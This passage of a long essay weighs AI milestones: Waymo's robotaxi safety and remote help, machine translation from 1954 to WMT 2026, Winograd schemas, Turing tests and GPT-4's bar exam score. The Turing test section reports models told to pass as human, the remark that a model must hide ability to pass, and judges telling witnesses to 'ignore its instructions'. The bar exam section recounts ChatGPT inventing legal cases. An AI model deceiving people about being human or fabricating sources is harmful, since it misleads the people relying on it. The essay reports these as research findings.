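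How often the cars need this help matters more than whether they need it, because every helper reduces the saving from having no driver. Brooks wrote in January that people believed it happened every few miles. Figures from California's transport regulator suggest a much lower rate, at least for help that involves a stop. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 such stops over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 206 miles and four for every hundred rides. Brooks may also have meant questions that staff answer while the car keeps moving. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so for now Waymo needs more helpers as its cars drive more.

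Maps and weather limit where the cars can go. Waymo surveys an area in detail, tests its cars there and opens the service only within a set boundary, which it later widens. Tesla has customers supervise its software on any road and learns from a fleet of about 7 million cars. So far, Waymo's slower method has produced far more rides without a driver. Waymo has mostly expanded in places with little snow, and Denver will be its first real test in a long winter.

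A developer also needs permission to operate. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* records that in August 2023 California allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise, a General Motors company, to run full commercial services in San Francisco. Within months, another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which dragged her along the street. Cruise was not fully open about what had happened. It stopped operating that year, and General Motors closed it in December 2024, despite its technical lead as the first company to run a regular service in the centre of a major city.

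Self-driving taxi companies also have to pay for cars, depots and staff. A program that plays Go can be copied for almost nothing, but every new city needs its own cars, and few companies can afford that. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though other businesses account for part of both figures. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Brooks thinks that in the United States only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox matter, and that if both failed the idea would be shelved for many years. Zoox runs cars without steering wheels in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. At the start of 2026, its rides were free and open only to people who had applied.

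### Are the cars safer than people?

Developers cannot prove a car safe before they release it, because deaths are too rare per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated the distance required in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. A fleet that causes r deaths per mile has a chance of about e^(−rn) of driving n miles without a death. That chance falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/r, so a fleet must drive about that far without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below r. For the American drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars more than twelve years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

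Waymo now covers that distance in less than a year and a half, based on the 50 million miles a quarter reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). But it had to put its cars on public roads first. People have also died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, whoever was to blame, and each death increases the distance required.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so researchers can measure them sooner. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and other researchers, most of them at Waymo, published a comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities. They used police reports and traffic counts to estimate how often human drivers crashed in the same areas, corrected for unreported minor crashes, and gave more weight to the busy districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with a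 suspected serious injury and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at junctions. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police reports and found 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

The differences are large, and two quite different methods agree on the direction. The methods would have to be badly wrong for Waymo's cars to be more dangerous than human drivers on the same streets. However, Waymo took part in both studies, and serious injuries were so rare that the estimates for them have a wide margin of error. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober person driving a new car. The 2025 comparison also left out freeways.

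California's regulator publishes a separate count, which Hubbard puts at 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, down from about 10 in the second quarter. The regulator counts any contact, however slight, and human drivers rarely report a scraped bumper, so the figure is useful for tracking Waymo over time but not for comparing it with human drivers.

Safety problems have twice led Waymo to stop offering freeway rides. It introduced them in the San Francisco area in late 2025, at first only for customers who had asked for them. On May 19, 2026, it withdrew from freeways after what Brooks calls a number of safety incidents, and it began to return at the end of July. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had driven into construction zones. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways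 after work zone incursions*, quotes the phrase "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market. Its spokesperson described the stop as temporary in Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

Waymo has twice had to withdraw from motorways in 2026, the kind of road that Dickmanns's van handled in 1987. Following a lane at speed was the easy part of motorway driving, and the van's road was empty, with no cones, closed lanes or workers on foot. A good average crash rate can also hide a specific fault. A person who misreads a construction zone affects only one car's driving, but thousands of Waymo's cars run similar software and may all misread it in the same way.

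### Rides, miles and drivers' pay

Waymo's customers took 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024, according to *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (Mathews, 2024). They took 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026. On November 17 a spokesperson still put the figure at over half a million, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) described the company as on a path to a million a week by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely.

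Waymo probably provides somewhat more than half a million rides a week. California alone had about 357,000 a week in September, a record, after a summer dip while Waymo's cars were off the freeways. But miles have grown faster than rides. In the third quarter, 47.9 percent of the miles Waymo drove in California had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Waymo may have added cars ahead of demand or been preparing new areas.

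Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026. November recall filings covered 4,488 vehicles, so Waymo would have to add thousands more in a few weeks to reach that target.

Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo drives about one in every 16,500 of those miles. At FutureSearch's more recent figure of 6 million miles a week, the share would be one in 10,600. With 20,000 cars, each driving as far as today's, it would be about one in 2,400.

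Waymo's share looks very different in the market where it competes. Uber and Lyft together provide 25 to 27 million trips a month in California, according to regulator figures that the blogger Donnelly cited in 2025. Waymo provided 1.53 million in September 2026, about one for every 17 of theirs. That may be enough for drivers to notice. In October 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reported that Los Angeles drivers had worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, based on an analysis by Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings.

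A before-and-after comparison in one city cannot show that Waymo was the cause. Protests in Los Angeles in the summer of 2025 reduced even Waymo's own rides, and drivers' hours also depend on fares and on how many other people sign up to drive. An earlier report by Gridwise Analytics (2026) is more helpful because it includes a comparison group. Trips per hour fell by 5.32 percent for drivers in five cities with robotaxis and by 2.56 percent nationwide, so about half of the decline in those cities would probably have happened anyway. The remaining 2.8 points are a rough estimate of Waymo's effect, since the five cities may differ from the rest of the country in other ways.

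### Has Etzioni's canary collapsed?

Etzioni's 2020 list of milestones included a car that drives as well as people, and by that wording the milestone had not been met as of December 2026. Waymo's cars still cannot take an unfamiliar freeway past roadworks into an unmapped town, as an ordinary driver can. However, Waymo's service is much bigger than any that existed in 2020, and where it operates it probably injures fewer people than human drivers do.

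That judgment may become harder to make as Waymo's service grows. Etzioni didn't say which roads the cars must handle, or whether a car that asks for help every 200 miles is driving as well as a person. If Waymo covered most American streets and needed help once in 10,000 miles, readers could reasonably disagree about whether the signpost had been reached, as Brooks and his critics already do about San Francisco.

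What a collapse would mean is also less clear than it was in 2020. Etzioni took driving as a sign of human-level AI, but Waymo has advanced by narrower means, adding a map for each city, a software update for power cuts and remote help from a person when a car cannot interpret a situation. If such additions eventually let the cars match human drivers everywhere, driving will have proved to be a task like Go, which can be mastered by a system built for it. But cases like the delivery truck on Brooks's hill may never run out, and may require a general understanding of what other people are doing. Etzioni's choice would then have been a good one, and the need for remote help should stop falling at a level that more maps and updates cannot reduce. California's figures show no change between the second and third quarters of 2026, but two quarters are far too few to show whether such a limit exists.

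## Machine translation

A bad translation can still be useful, for example to someone who only wants the gist of a foreign newspaper article, whereas a driverless taxi has to be about as safe as a human driver before a company can offer rides. Machine translation therefore had millions of users before any company claimed that it matched professional translators. Even so, the first forecasts about it were far too optimistic.

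### The 1954 demonstration

On January 7, 1954, reporters at IBM's New York headquarters watched a computer translate Russian sentences into English. The woman who typed them in knew no Russian. IBM had built the system with Georgetown University, where Leon Dostert ran the language institute. Dostert had organised the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials and had attended the first conference on machine translation, in 1952, as a sceptic.

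At the demonstration, Dostert forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might well be converting meaning between several languages in "important functional areas", but he did not specify the areas. He was more cautious than many headline writers, acknowledging that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But he also guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected to have a computer designed specifically for translation within three to five years.

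The 1954 system had six rules and 250 dictionary entries, some of them only word endings. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reconstructs how it worked. Each entry had at most two English equivalents and some code numbers, and the rules used the codes of neighbouring words to choose an equivalent or change the word order. For example, the Russian verb *yavlyayetsya* could become "appears" or "constitutes", depending on the code of the word before it. The linguist Paul Garvin had given "Vladimir" a code that selected "appears", producing "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". The word for "understanding" had a different code, which produced "International understanding constitutes an important factor in decision of political questions".

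Garvin could make these codes work without writing a grammar of Russian because he knew which sentences would be translated. In a sentence about "the science of oxygen compounds", the subject was "science", but the code that selected "constitutes" belonged to "compounds", which happened to stand next to the verb. The same verb can also mean "is", as in "he is the director", but the codes would have translated it as "appears" in a sentence saying what Vladimir's job was.

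Most of the sixty or so sentences described chemical processes, as in "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". The program could have handled more sentences of this pattern if Garvin had added more nouns. But the demonstration included no questions, negatives or sentences with more than one clause. Georgetown's researchers studied the coding for a few months, then abandoned it.

The demonstration did raise money, which was another of Dostert's aims. The Central Intelligence Agency, through the National Science Foundation, gave a large Georgetown project about $400,000 over the first three years and nearly $1.5 million after that. Other American and European groups started work soon afterwards, as did the Soviet Union.

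### What ALPAC found

By the mid-1960s the American government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related work. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the agencies funding the work. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as producing useful text with no human translation or editing. By that definition, no one had achieved it for general scientific writing or was about to. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output, and the whole process was slightly slower and more expensive than ordinary translation.

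ALPAC printed passages from four systems' translations of the same article on space biology. In the US Air Force's version, cells of different tissues became "cages of different fabrics". A system in Italy, based on Georgetown's, translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Both mistakes come from using a common meaning of a word without regard to the subject. Garvin had avoided this problem by choosing which sentences to translate.

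The committee also printed eleven sentences from the 1954 system and observed that they read better than output from ten years later. Hutchins criticises this comparison for ignoring how artificial the demonstration was. His criticism seems only partly fair, because ALPAC described the early sentences as "simple, or selected" and their quality as "deceptively encouraging".

Machine translation was neither cheap nor quick enough to make up for its poor quality. In a 1965 study using Russian physics documents, people who read raw machine output were 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Readers of edited machine output were still 11 percent slower, and their comprehension was 13 percent lower. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 from contract translators, and took an average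 of 109 days per document. Human translators were also in good supply, with about 500 looking for jobs through the federal employment office in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

ALPAC was more hopeful about computers as aids to translators. At a German military translation agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document. In a small trial there, translators without the glossary took 66 percent longer on average. ALPAC also wanted the government to keep funding research on language. Nelson (1967) reported in Science that the sponsoring agencies had been losing confidence and cutting funds for four or five years, so the decline had begun before ALPAC's report.

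The 1954 demonstration did not lead to useful machine translation within the time Dostert predicted. Anyone who had asked to type in a new sentence that day could have seen signs that it would not.

### Neural translation

In September 2016 Google described a new system based on neural networks. Its existing system was phrase-based, meaning that it found likely translations for short runs of words and fitted them together. A neural system first turns the whole source sentence into lists of numbers, then writes the translation one piece at a time. At every step it takes account of the source and of what it has already written:

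P(translation | source) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | source, word 1) × P(word 3 | source, words 1 and 2) × …

Engineers train the network on millions of sentences with human translations, adjusting it to make the human versions more probable. The network learns from these examples which words make "appears" or "constitutes" more likely, so nobody has to write a rule for them. Google also split rare words into fragments so that the system could handle words outside a fixed vocabulary.

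To test the system, Google took 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each language pair, and asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) gives these averages:

| Translation | Old system | Neural system | Human | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% |
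| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% |
| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% |

Google summarised this as a reduction in translation errors of roughly 60 percent. The figure measures how much of the gap between the old system and human translators the new system closed, not how many errors it removed. That is still a very large improvement for a single change of method. Google's researchers added that the sentences were fairly simple and presented without context, and that raters did not always fully understand them.

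### The dispute over human parity

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese to English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give to machine and human translations. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers' median forecast was that machines would take seven years to translate as well as a bilingual amateur.

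Microsoft used news articles from the 2017 round of WMT, the field's yearly translation contest. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Microsoft corrected for harsh and lenient raters by converting each score into its distance from that rater's average. These are the raw averages from its main comparison:

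| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| Professional translation, done from scratch | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output, corrected by a person | 67.3 |
| Winner of the 2017 contest (Sogou) | 62.3 |
| The contest's own human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translation service | 56.0 |
| Google's public translation service | 54.1 |

A test that looks for no significant difference is easier to pass with fewer or more careless ratings, since these make a real difference harder to detect. Microsoft guarded against this by collecting more than 25,000 ratings in six rounds and excluding workers who failed to notice deliberately damaged translations.

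A bigger problem is that "human parity" depends on which human translation is the standard. Raters could not separate Sogou's 2017 system from the contest's own human translation, so by Microsoft's definition Sogou had already reached parity with that translation. Microsoft knew that the translation contained errors and paid for a better one, which made its test harder and its result more convincing.

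The system that reached parity also differed from the one the public was using. It combined the outputs of nine models and scored 13 points higher than the service Microsoft ran five months earlier. Hassan and colleagues said the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text.

Five months later, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested the same machine and human translations differently in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). They hired professional translators with nearly 14 years of experience on average and showed them the two versions side by side. Four judged which version expressed the Chinese more adequately. Another four saw only the English and judged which was better written. Each translator rated 120 single sentences and 55 whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

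| Question | What raters saw | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Human share, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More adequate? | Single sentences | 86 | 103 | 46% |
| More adequate? | Whole articles | 104 | 74 | 58% |
| Better English? | Single sentences | 106 | 66 | 62% |
| Better English? | Whole articles | 99 | 44 | 69% |

The professionals found no significant difference between the human and machine translations when they judged single sentences for adequacy, as Microsoft's crowd workers had also found. But they significantly preferred the human translations when they judged whole articles.

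Raters who saw one sentence at a time could not notice when a name was translated inconsistently across an article. In one six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" every time, while the machine called it "WeChat Move", "WeChat mobile" and "Twitter Move Car" in different places. Anyone who reads Chinese can see that "Twitter" is wrong. But "WeChat Move" looks acceptable in a single sentence and becomes an error only when the same article also mentions "WeChat mobile", because a reader will think that there are two apps. The system translated each sentence separately, so it had no means of keeping the name consistent.

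Läubli and colleagues overturned Microsoft's claim of parity, partly by having raters judge whole articles. Their raters also preferred the human translations of single sentences when judging only the English, which Microsoft had not asked its raters to do. The study was small, and the translators often disagreed with each other. The machine was also not far behind. Professional translators who could see the Chinese preferred its version of a whole article in 74 of the 178 cases where they had a preference.

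### Translation quality since 2018

The objection that translations are judged sentence by sentence no longer applies to the main contest. For its 2025 round, WMT supplied whole documents and had professional annotators mark the errors in most languages. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that the best system in each language in 2024 had almost always scored between 90 and 100 out of 100, and that the top systems made hardly any errors from English to Spanish. The organisers therefore needed harder texts for 2025. They used a program that predicts how difficult a text will be to translate, and kept the news articles, social media threads and speech recordings it rated most difficult.

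*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that even on these texts, human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, annotators rated at least one machine higher, a better result than Microsoft's 2018 definition required, and on a harder test. The best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose large language model rather than a translation program.

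A system that beats the contest's human translation may still be worse than the best translators. Microsoft found in 2018 that human reference translations were sometimes "of remarkably poor quality". In separate tests, Kocmi and colleagues found that leading systems had trouble with non-standard writing, specialised terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

Results for widely used languages are also a poor guide to the rest. Hassan and colleagues had observed that translation quality roughly tracks the amount of translated text available for training. In 2025, WMT first included translation from English into Maasai, spoken in Kenya, and Bhojpuri, spoken in India. Success in Spanish or Chinese depends partly on a supply of translated examples that Maasai lacks, so people who need Maasai translation need evidence from Maasai itself.

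The 2026 contest was harder again. The AI company Cohere had people check the same system's translations of the 2024 and 2026 texts. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes the 2024 set as "nearly solved" for languages with plenty of data, and the 2026 set as much more difficult. The comparison is approximate because the two checks used somewhat different annotators, but it suggests that a near-perfect score in 2024 partly reflected easy texts.

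### Use came before parity

Google said in April 2016 that more than 500 million people used Google Translate, five months before it described its neural system and almost two years before Microsoft's claim of human parity. Human parity therefore came too late to be a sign that machine translation was about to matter.

Parity with human translators was a poor predictor of use because most people who used free translation websites would never have hired a translator and would otherwise not have read the text at all. ALPAC's readers in the 1960s could also get some information from raw machine output, but they had to wait months for it, and it cost about as much as a human translation. A free website that translates in a second is worth using even if the quality is much lower.

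Parity matters more for paid translation, but machine translation was in use early there too. Hassan and colleagues noticed that crowd translators often ran the text through an online service and sometimes did not correct the result. Many professionals now post-edit, which means they correct a machine's draft. In Microsoft's 2018 ratings, post-edited translations scored slightly below those done from scratch. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports the reverse, with an average rank among all the entries of 1.3 for post-edited translations and 13.3 for those done from scratch. However, a program produced that ranking without any human judgements. In the 2025 contest, the system that ranked first on automatic scores in all but one language pair did considerably worse with human annotators.

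*Lost in Translation*, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025), provides the best evidence on jobs. It compares local job markets in the United States from 2010 to 2023. For each extra percentage point of growth in the use of Google Translate, growth in translators' employment was about 0.7 percentage points lower. Frey and Llanos-Paredes estimate that the country would otherwise have added about 28,000 more translator jobs. These are jobs that were never created, not dismissals, and areas that took up Google Translate quickly may have differed in other ways that affected employment. Much of the period came before any system could match a professional on a whole document, so employers evidently did not wait for parity before slowing their hiring of translators.

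In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of interpreters and translators would grow by about 2 percent between 2024 and 2034, slower than the average for all jobs. The category includes people who interpret speech in courts and hospitals, so employment of those who translate documents could fall even if the total grows.

Translators report more damage. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36 percent of the translators who replied said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced their income. Members chose whether to answer, and those who had lost work had more reason to. Still, pay can fall even when the number of jobs does not. When ALPAC tested post-editing in the 1960s, translators took as long to post-edit as to translate from scratch, yet they said they would accept less per word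 for it.

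## The bar exam and tests of language understanding

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing whether a machine understands language with sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large." English readers have to work out what "it" refers to, though they usually do so without noticing. A translator has to know in order to choose the right French pronoun, because *trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine. Etzioni's question to Alexa about a trophy and a carry-on was a version of this sentence, Levesque's best-known example.

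### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Levesque named his test after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, which changes the noun a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. The program sees one sentence of the pair, chosen at random, and picks one of the two nouns. Guessing scores 50 percent. So does any rule that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, because it gets exactly one sentence of each pair right. People score about 95 percent.

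Levesque also tried to rule out shortcuts. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of sentences he would not have allowed. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy because pills cannot be pregnant. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is too easy because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together, so a program could find the answer by counting words. Levesque thought that without such clues a machine would need common sense, such as knowing that a thing won't fit into a container smaller than itself. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern described the answers as obvious to people but hard to find from statistics about text. They also saw practical advantages over the Turing test, since a Winograd test needs no judges and does not reward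 deception.

Some researchers doubted the test from the start. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. The researcher Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably beat the test.

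Nobody had come close to passing the Winograd Schema Challenge by 2016, when it ran as a contest for the only time. The first round used 60 pronoun problems from books and newspapers, which are easier to collect than true schemas. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz reported that six systems entered and none reached the second round. Most relied on knowledge their builders had entered by hand, which covered only the examples already published.

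| Date | Best result | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | The contest's 60 pronoun problems |
| 2018 | 57.1% | 285 schema sentences |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | 273 of those sentences |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | The same 273 |

The 2018 result, which *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) describes as the first better than chance, came eight years after Levesque's proposal. The remaining gains took about a year. Vid Kocijan, who led the May 2019 work, was a graduate student at the time, as Hovy had predicted. The successful systems were language models further trained on similar pronoun problems.

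### Why 90 percent showed so little

Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the challenge, concluded that it was easy for people and easy to score but did not test common sense. One fault was that some schemas broke Levesque's rules. In one, a falling tree smashes a roof in a storm, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can work out what "it" means just by knowing that "roof" often appears with "repaired". Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273. That fault explains little by itself, since a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57 percent. When a later study also corrected for lenient scoring and for overlap with the models' training text, the models' performance dropped significantly.

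A more basic mistake was to assume that a machine must solve the problem as a person does. People use what they know about trophies and suitcases to interpret the pronoun, so Levesque and his colleagues expected a successful program to have that knowledge and be able to use it elsewhere. A model trained on half a trillion words can instead learn enough patterns of language to choose the right noun. Models that chose correctly were often unable to pick the correct explanation for their choice. Several researchers had suggested asking for explanations, but the organisers decided against it because they saw no clear way to mark them.

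The test also covered very little common-sense knowledge. Davis could write only about three schemas an hour, and the collection barely touched on ethics, crafts or what one person believes about another's beliefs.

These criticisms apply best to the models of 2019. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledged that the study of shortcuts had covered only models specially trained on pronoun problems, and that newer models were succeeding without that training. The 2019 score was therefore weak evidence of common sense, but it was good evidence that training a large model on text worked. That method had raised the best score from near chance to 90 percent, and it produced ChatGPT three years later. Someone who asked only which technique had worked, and not whether the models understood language, would have been watching the right technology. They could not have learned this from the 2016 Go match.

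### The Turing test in 2025 and 2026

Levesque had hoped to replace the Turing test, but researchers kept running it. In Turing's version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 students and paid online workers and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. They told every language model to convince the judge that it was human. In some games they also told the model to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

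| System | Persona | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

A model passes if judges cannot reliably tell it from a person, which would mean they pick it as the human about 50 percent of the time. GPT-4.5 scored higher than that, as judges picked it more often than the actual person. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges were not simply guessing.

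The test mostly measured impersonation. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it is far more capable at almost any other task. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without improving its reasoning. Judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They were most accurate when they made a strange remark or told the other party to ignore its instructions. A witness who did not know something that any AI would know was probably a person, so a model has to hide some of its ability in order to pass.

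At least for five-minute games, GPT-4.5's result counts against Etzioni's view that only a machine with human-level intelligence could pass the full Turing test. His canary requires a substantive conversation, and small talk with a stranger does not meet that condition.

Turing tests with stricter rules may produce different results. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. They called claims that AI had passed the test premature. But they tested GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4.5, so the rules may not explain the difference. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.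 They were clearly not good at spotting the machine, though 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability to do so.

### GPT-4 takes the bar exam

Almost every American state requires lawyers to pass a bar exam, and many use the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes twelve hours over two days. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. The rest come from six essays and two performance tests, in which candidates draft a document such as a memo using a file of facts and a small library of legal materials. States set the pass mark between 260 and 273 out of 400 points. Most candidates have spent at least seven years in higher education, and about one in five fail on their first attempt.

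In December 2022 the legal scholars Michael Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the multiple-choice part of an official practice bar exam. They reported in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) that it got 50.3 percent right with the best prompt they found. Guessing would give 25 percent, the average student gets 68 percent, and passing requires roughly 60 percent. The prompt asked the model to rank its three best answers, and the correct one was among its top two 71 percent of the time. Bommarito and Katz took this as a sign that the model often had the relevant legal knowledge but lost points because the questions were deliberately confusing.

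"GPT Takes the Bar Exam" called it "quite possible" that a model would pass within 0 to 18 months. GPT-4 passed less than three months later. The forecast was right, but it was hard to get wrong because its range started at zero and had no probability attached. It also rested partly on anecdotes about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The surprise that Michael Bommarito and Daniel Katz reported in the paper is more informative. After two decades of work on related problems, neither had expected GPT-3.5 to do so well, so even specialists had only a few months' notice.

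OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 scored 297 points on the exam and ChatGPT scored 213. GPT-4 answered 75.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly and averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both written parts. Katz's university, Illinois Tech, said in a press release, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), that the result proved AI could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". OpenAI said that GPT-4 had scored in around the top 10 percent of test-takers, and newspapers and legal scholars repeated the claim.

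### The top 10 percent of whom?

OpenAI never explained how it had calculated GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam, and the exam's organisers do not publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure matched a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the February exam have already failed the July one. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam, and repeaters score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups.

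| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez estimated the last two rows by assuming that first-time scores follow a bell curve. On that curve, 31 percent of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62 percent score below GPT-4. The share of successful candidates that GPT-4 beat is therefore:

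(62 − 31) ÷ (100 − 31) = 45 percent

His abstract gives 48 percent, but 45 percent fits his other figures. This group is the relevant one for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, and GPT-4 scored slightly below the middle of it.

The written scores are also less certain than the multiple-choice scores. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and got almost the same result, 75.6 percent. But two of the original researchers had marked the written answers by comparing them with good answers published by the state of Maryland. They had no official marking guide or examiner training, and at first they knew which answers came from the model. Katz and colleagues said they had marked conservatively and that outside lawyers who saw samples gave the same or higher scores. Martínez calculated that if the written score was nine points too high, GPT-4 would fall to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates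 on the written part.

Even so, GPT-4 could have lost 27 points and still passed in most states, so only the claim that it scored in the top 10 percent fails. This is a reason to define exam milestones by a pass mark, which the examiners set, rather than by a rank, which changes with the comparison group.

### What a pass means for a person and for a model

A bar exam tests a small sample of what lawyers do. This works reasonably well for people because someone with one of the abilities a lawyer needs tends to have the others. Someone who can answer 200 questions about contracts and evidence has almost certainly been to law school, and can also remember what a client said last week and look up a case before citing it. Examiners can take those last two abilities for granted in a person but not in a model. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* observes that GPT-4 passed although it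 lacked memory, reliable extended reasoning and the ability to stick to known facts, all of which a practising lawyer needs.

Human candidates take the exam without books, but Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect took it with the books open, because it had absorbed so much text in training. OpenAI checked that the exam questions were not in GPT-4's training data, which rules out copying but not practice on thousands of similar questions. *Caveat Lector* (2024) adds that outsiders could not judge how much this helped, because OpenAI kept the details of the training secret. How the model learned the law matters to a client only when a case does not resemble the training text, and an exam on standard topics contains few such cases.

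Exam questions also provide all the facts. In one sample question, a train hits a man's car, and a neighbour who was not there will testify that the train always sounds its whistle. The candidate has to decide whether a court would admit this testimony. A lawyer with the same case would first have to find the neighbour, and might discover that the client had left something out. Candidates need to know the law for most of the exam, but the performance tests provide that too. Martínez points out that the law candidates have to know is a general version, not the law of any particular state.

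Finally, the exam does not test a lawyer's duty to check sources, so a model that tends to invent them could lose few marks and still cause serious trouble in court. A model cannot invent a case in a multiple-choice test because it can only choose from four answers, but a lawyer who files a brief has to make sure that every case in it exists. In June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

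Compared with people who had passed the exam, GPT-4 did worst on the written parts, which Martínez thought came closest to a lawyer's daily work. He suggested that lawyers might feel some temporary relief, but this conclusion applied only to GPT-4, and he expected later systems to go far beyond it.

### AI in legal work since 2023

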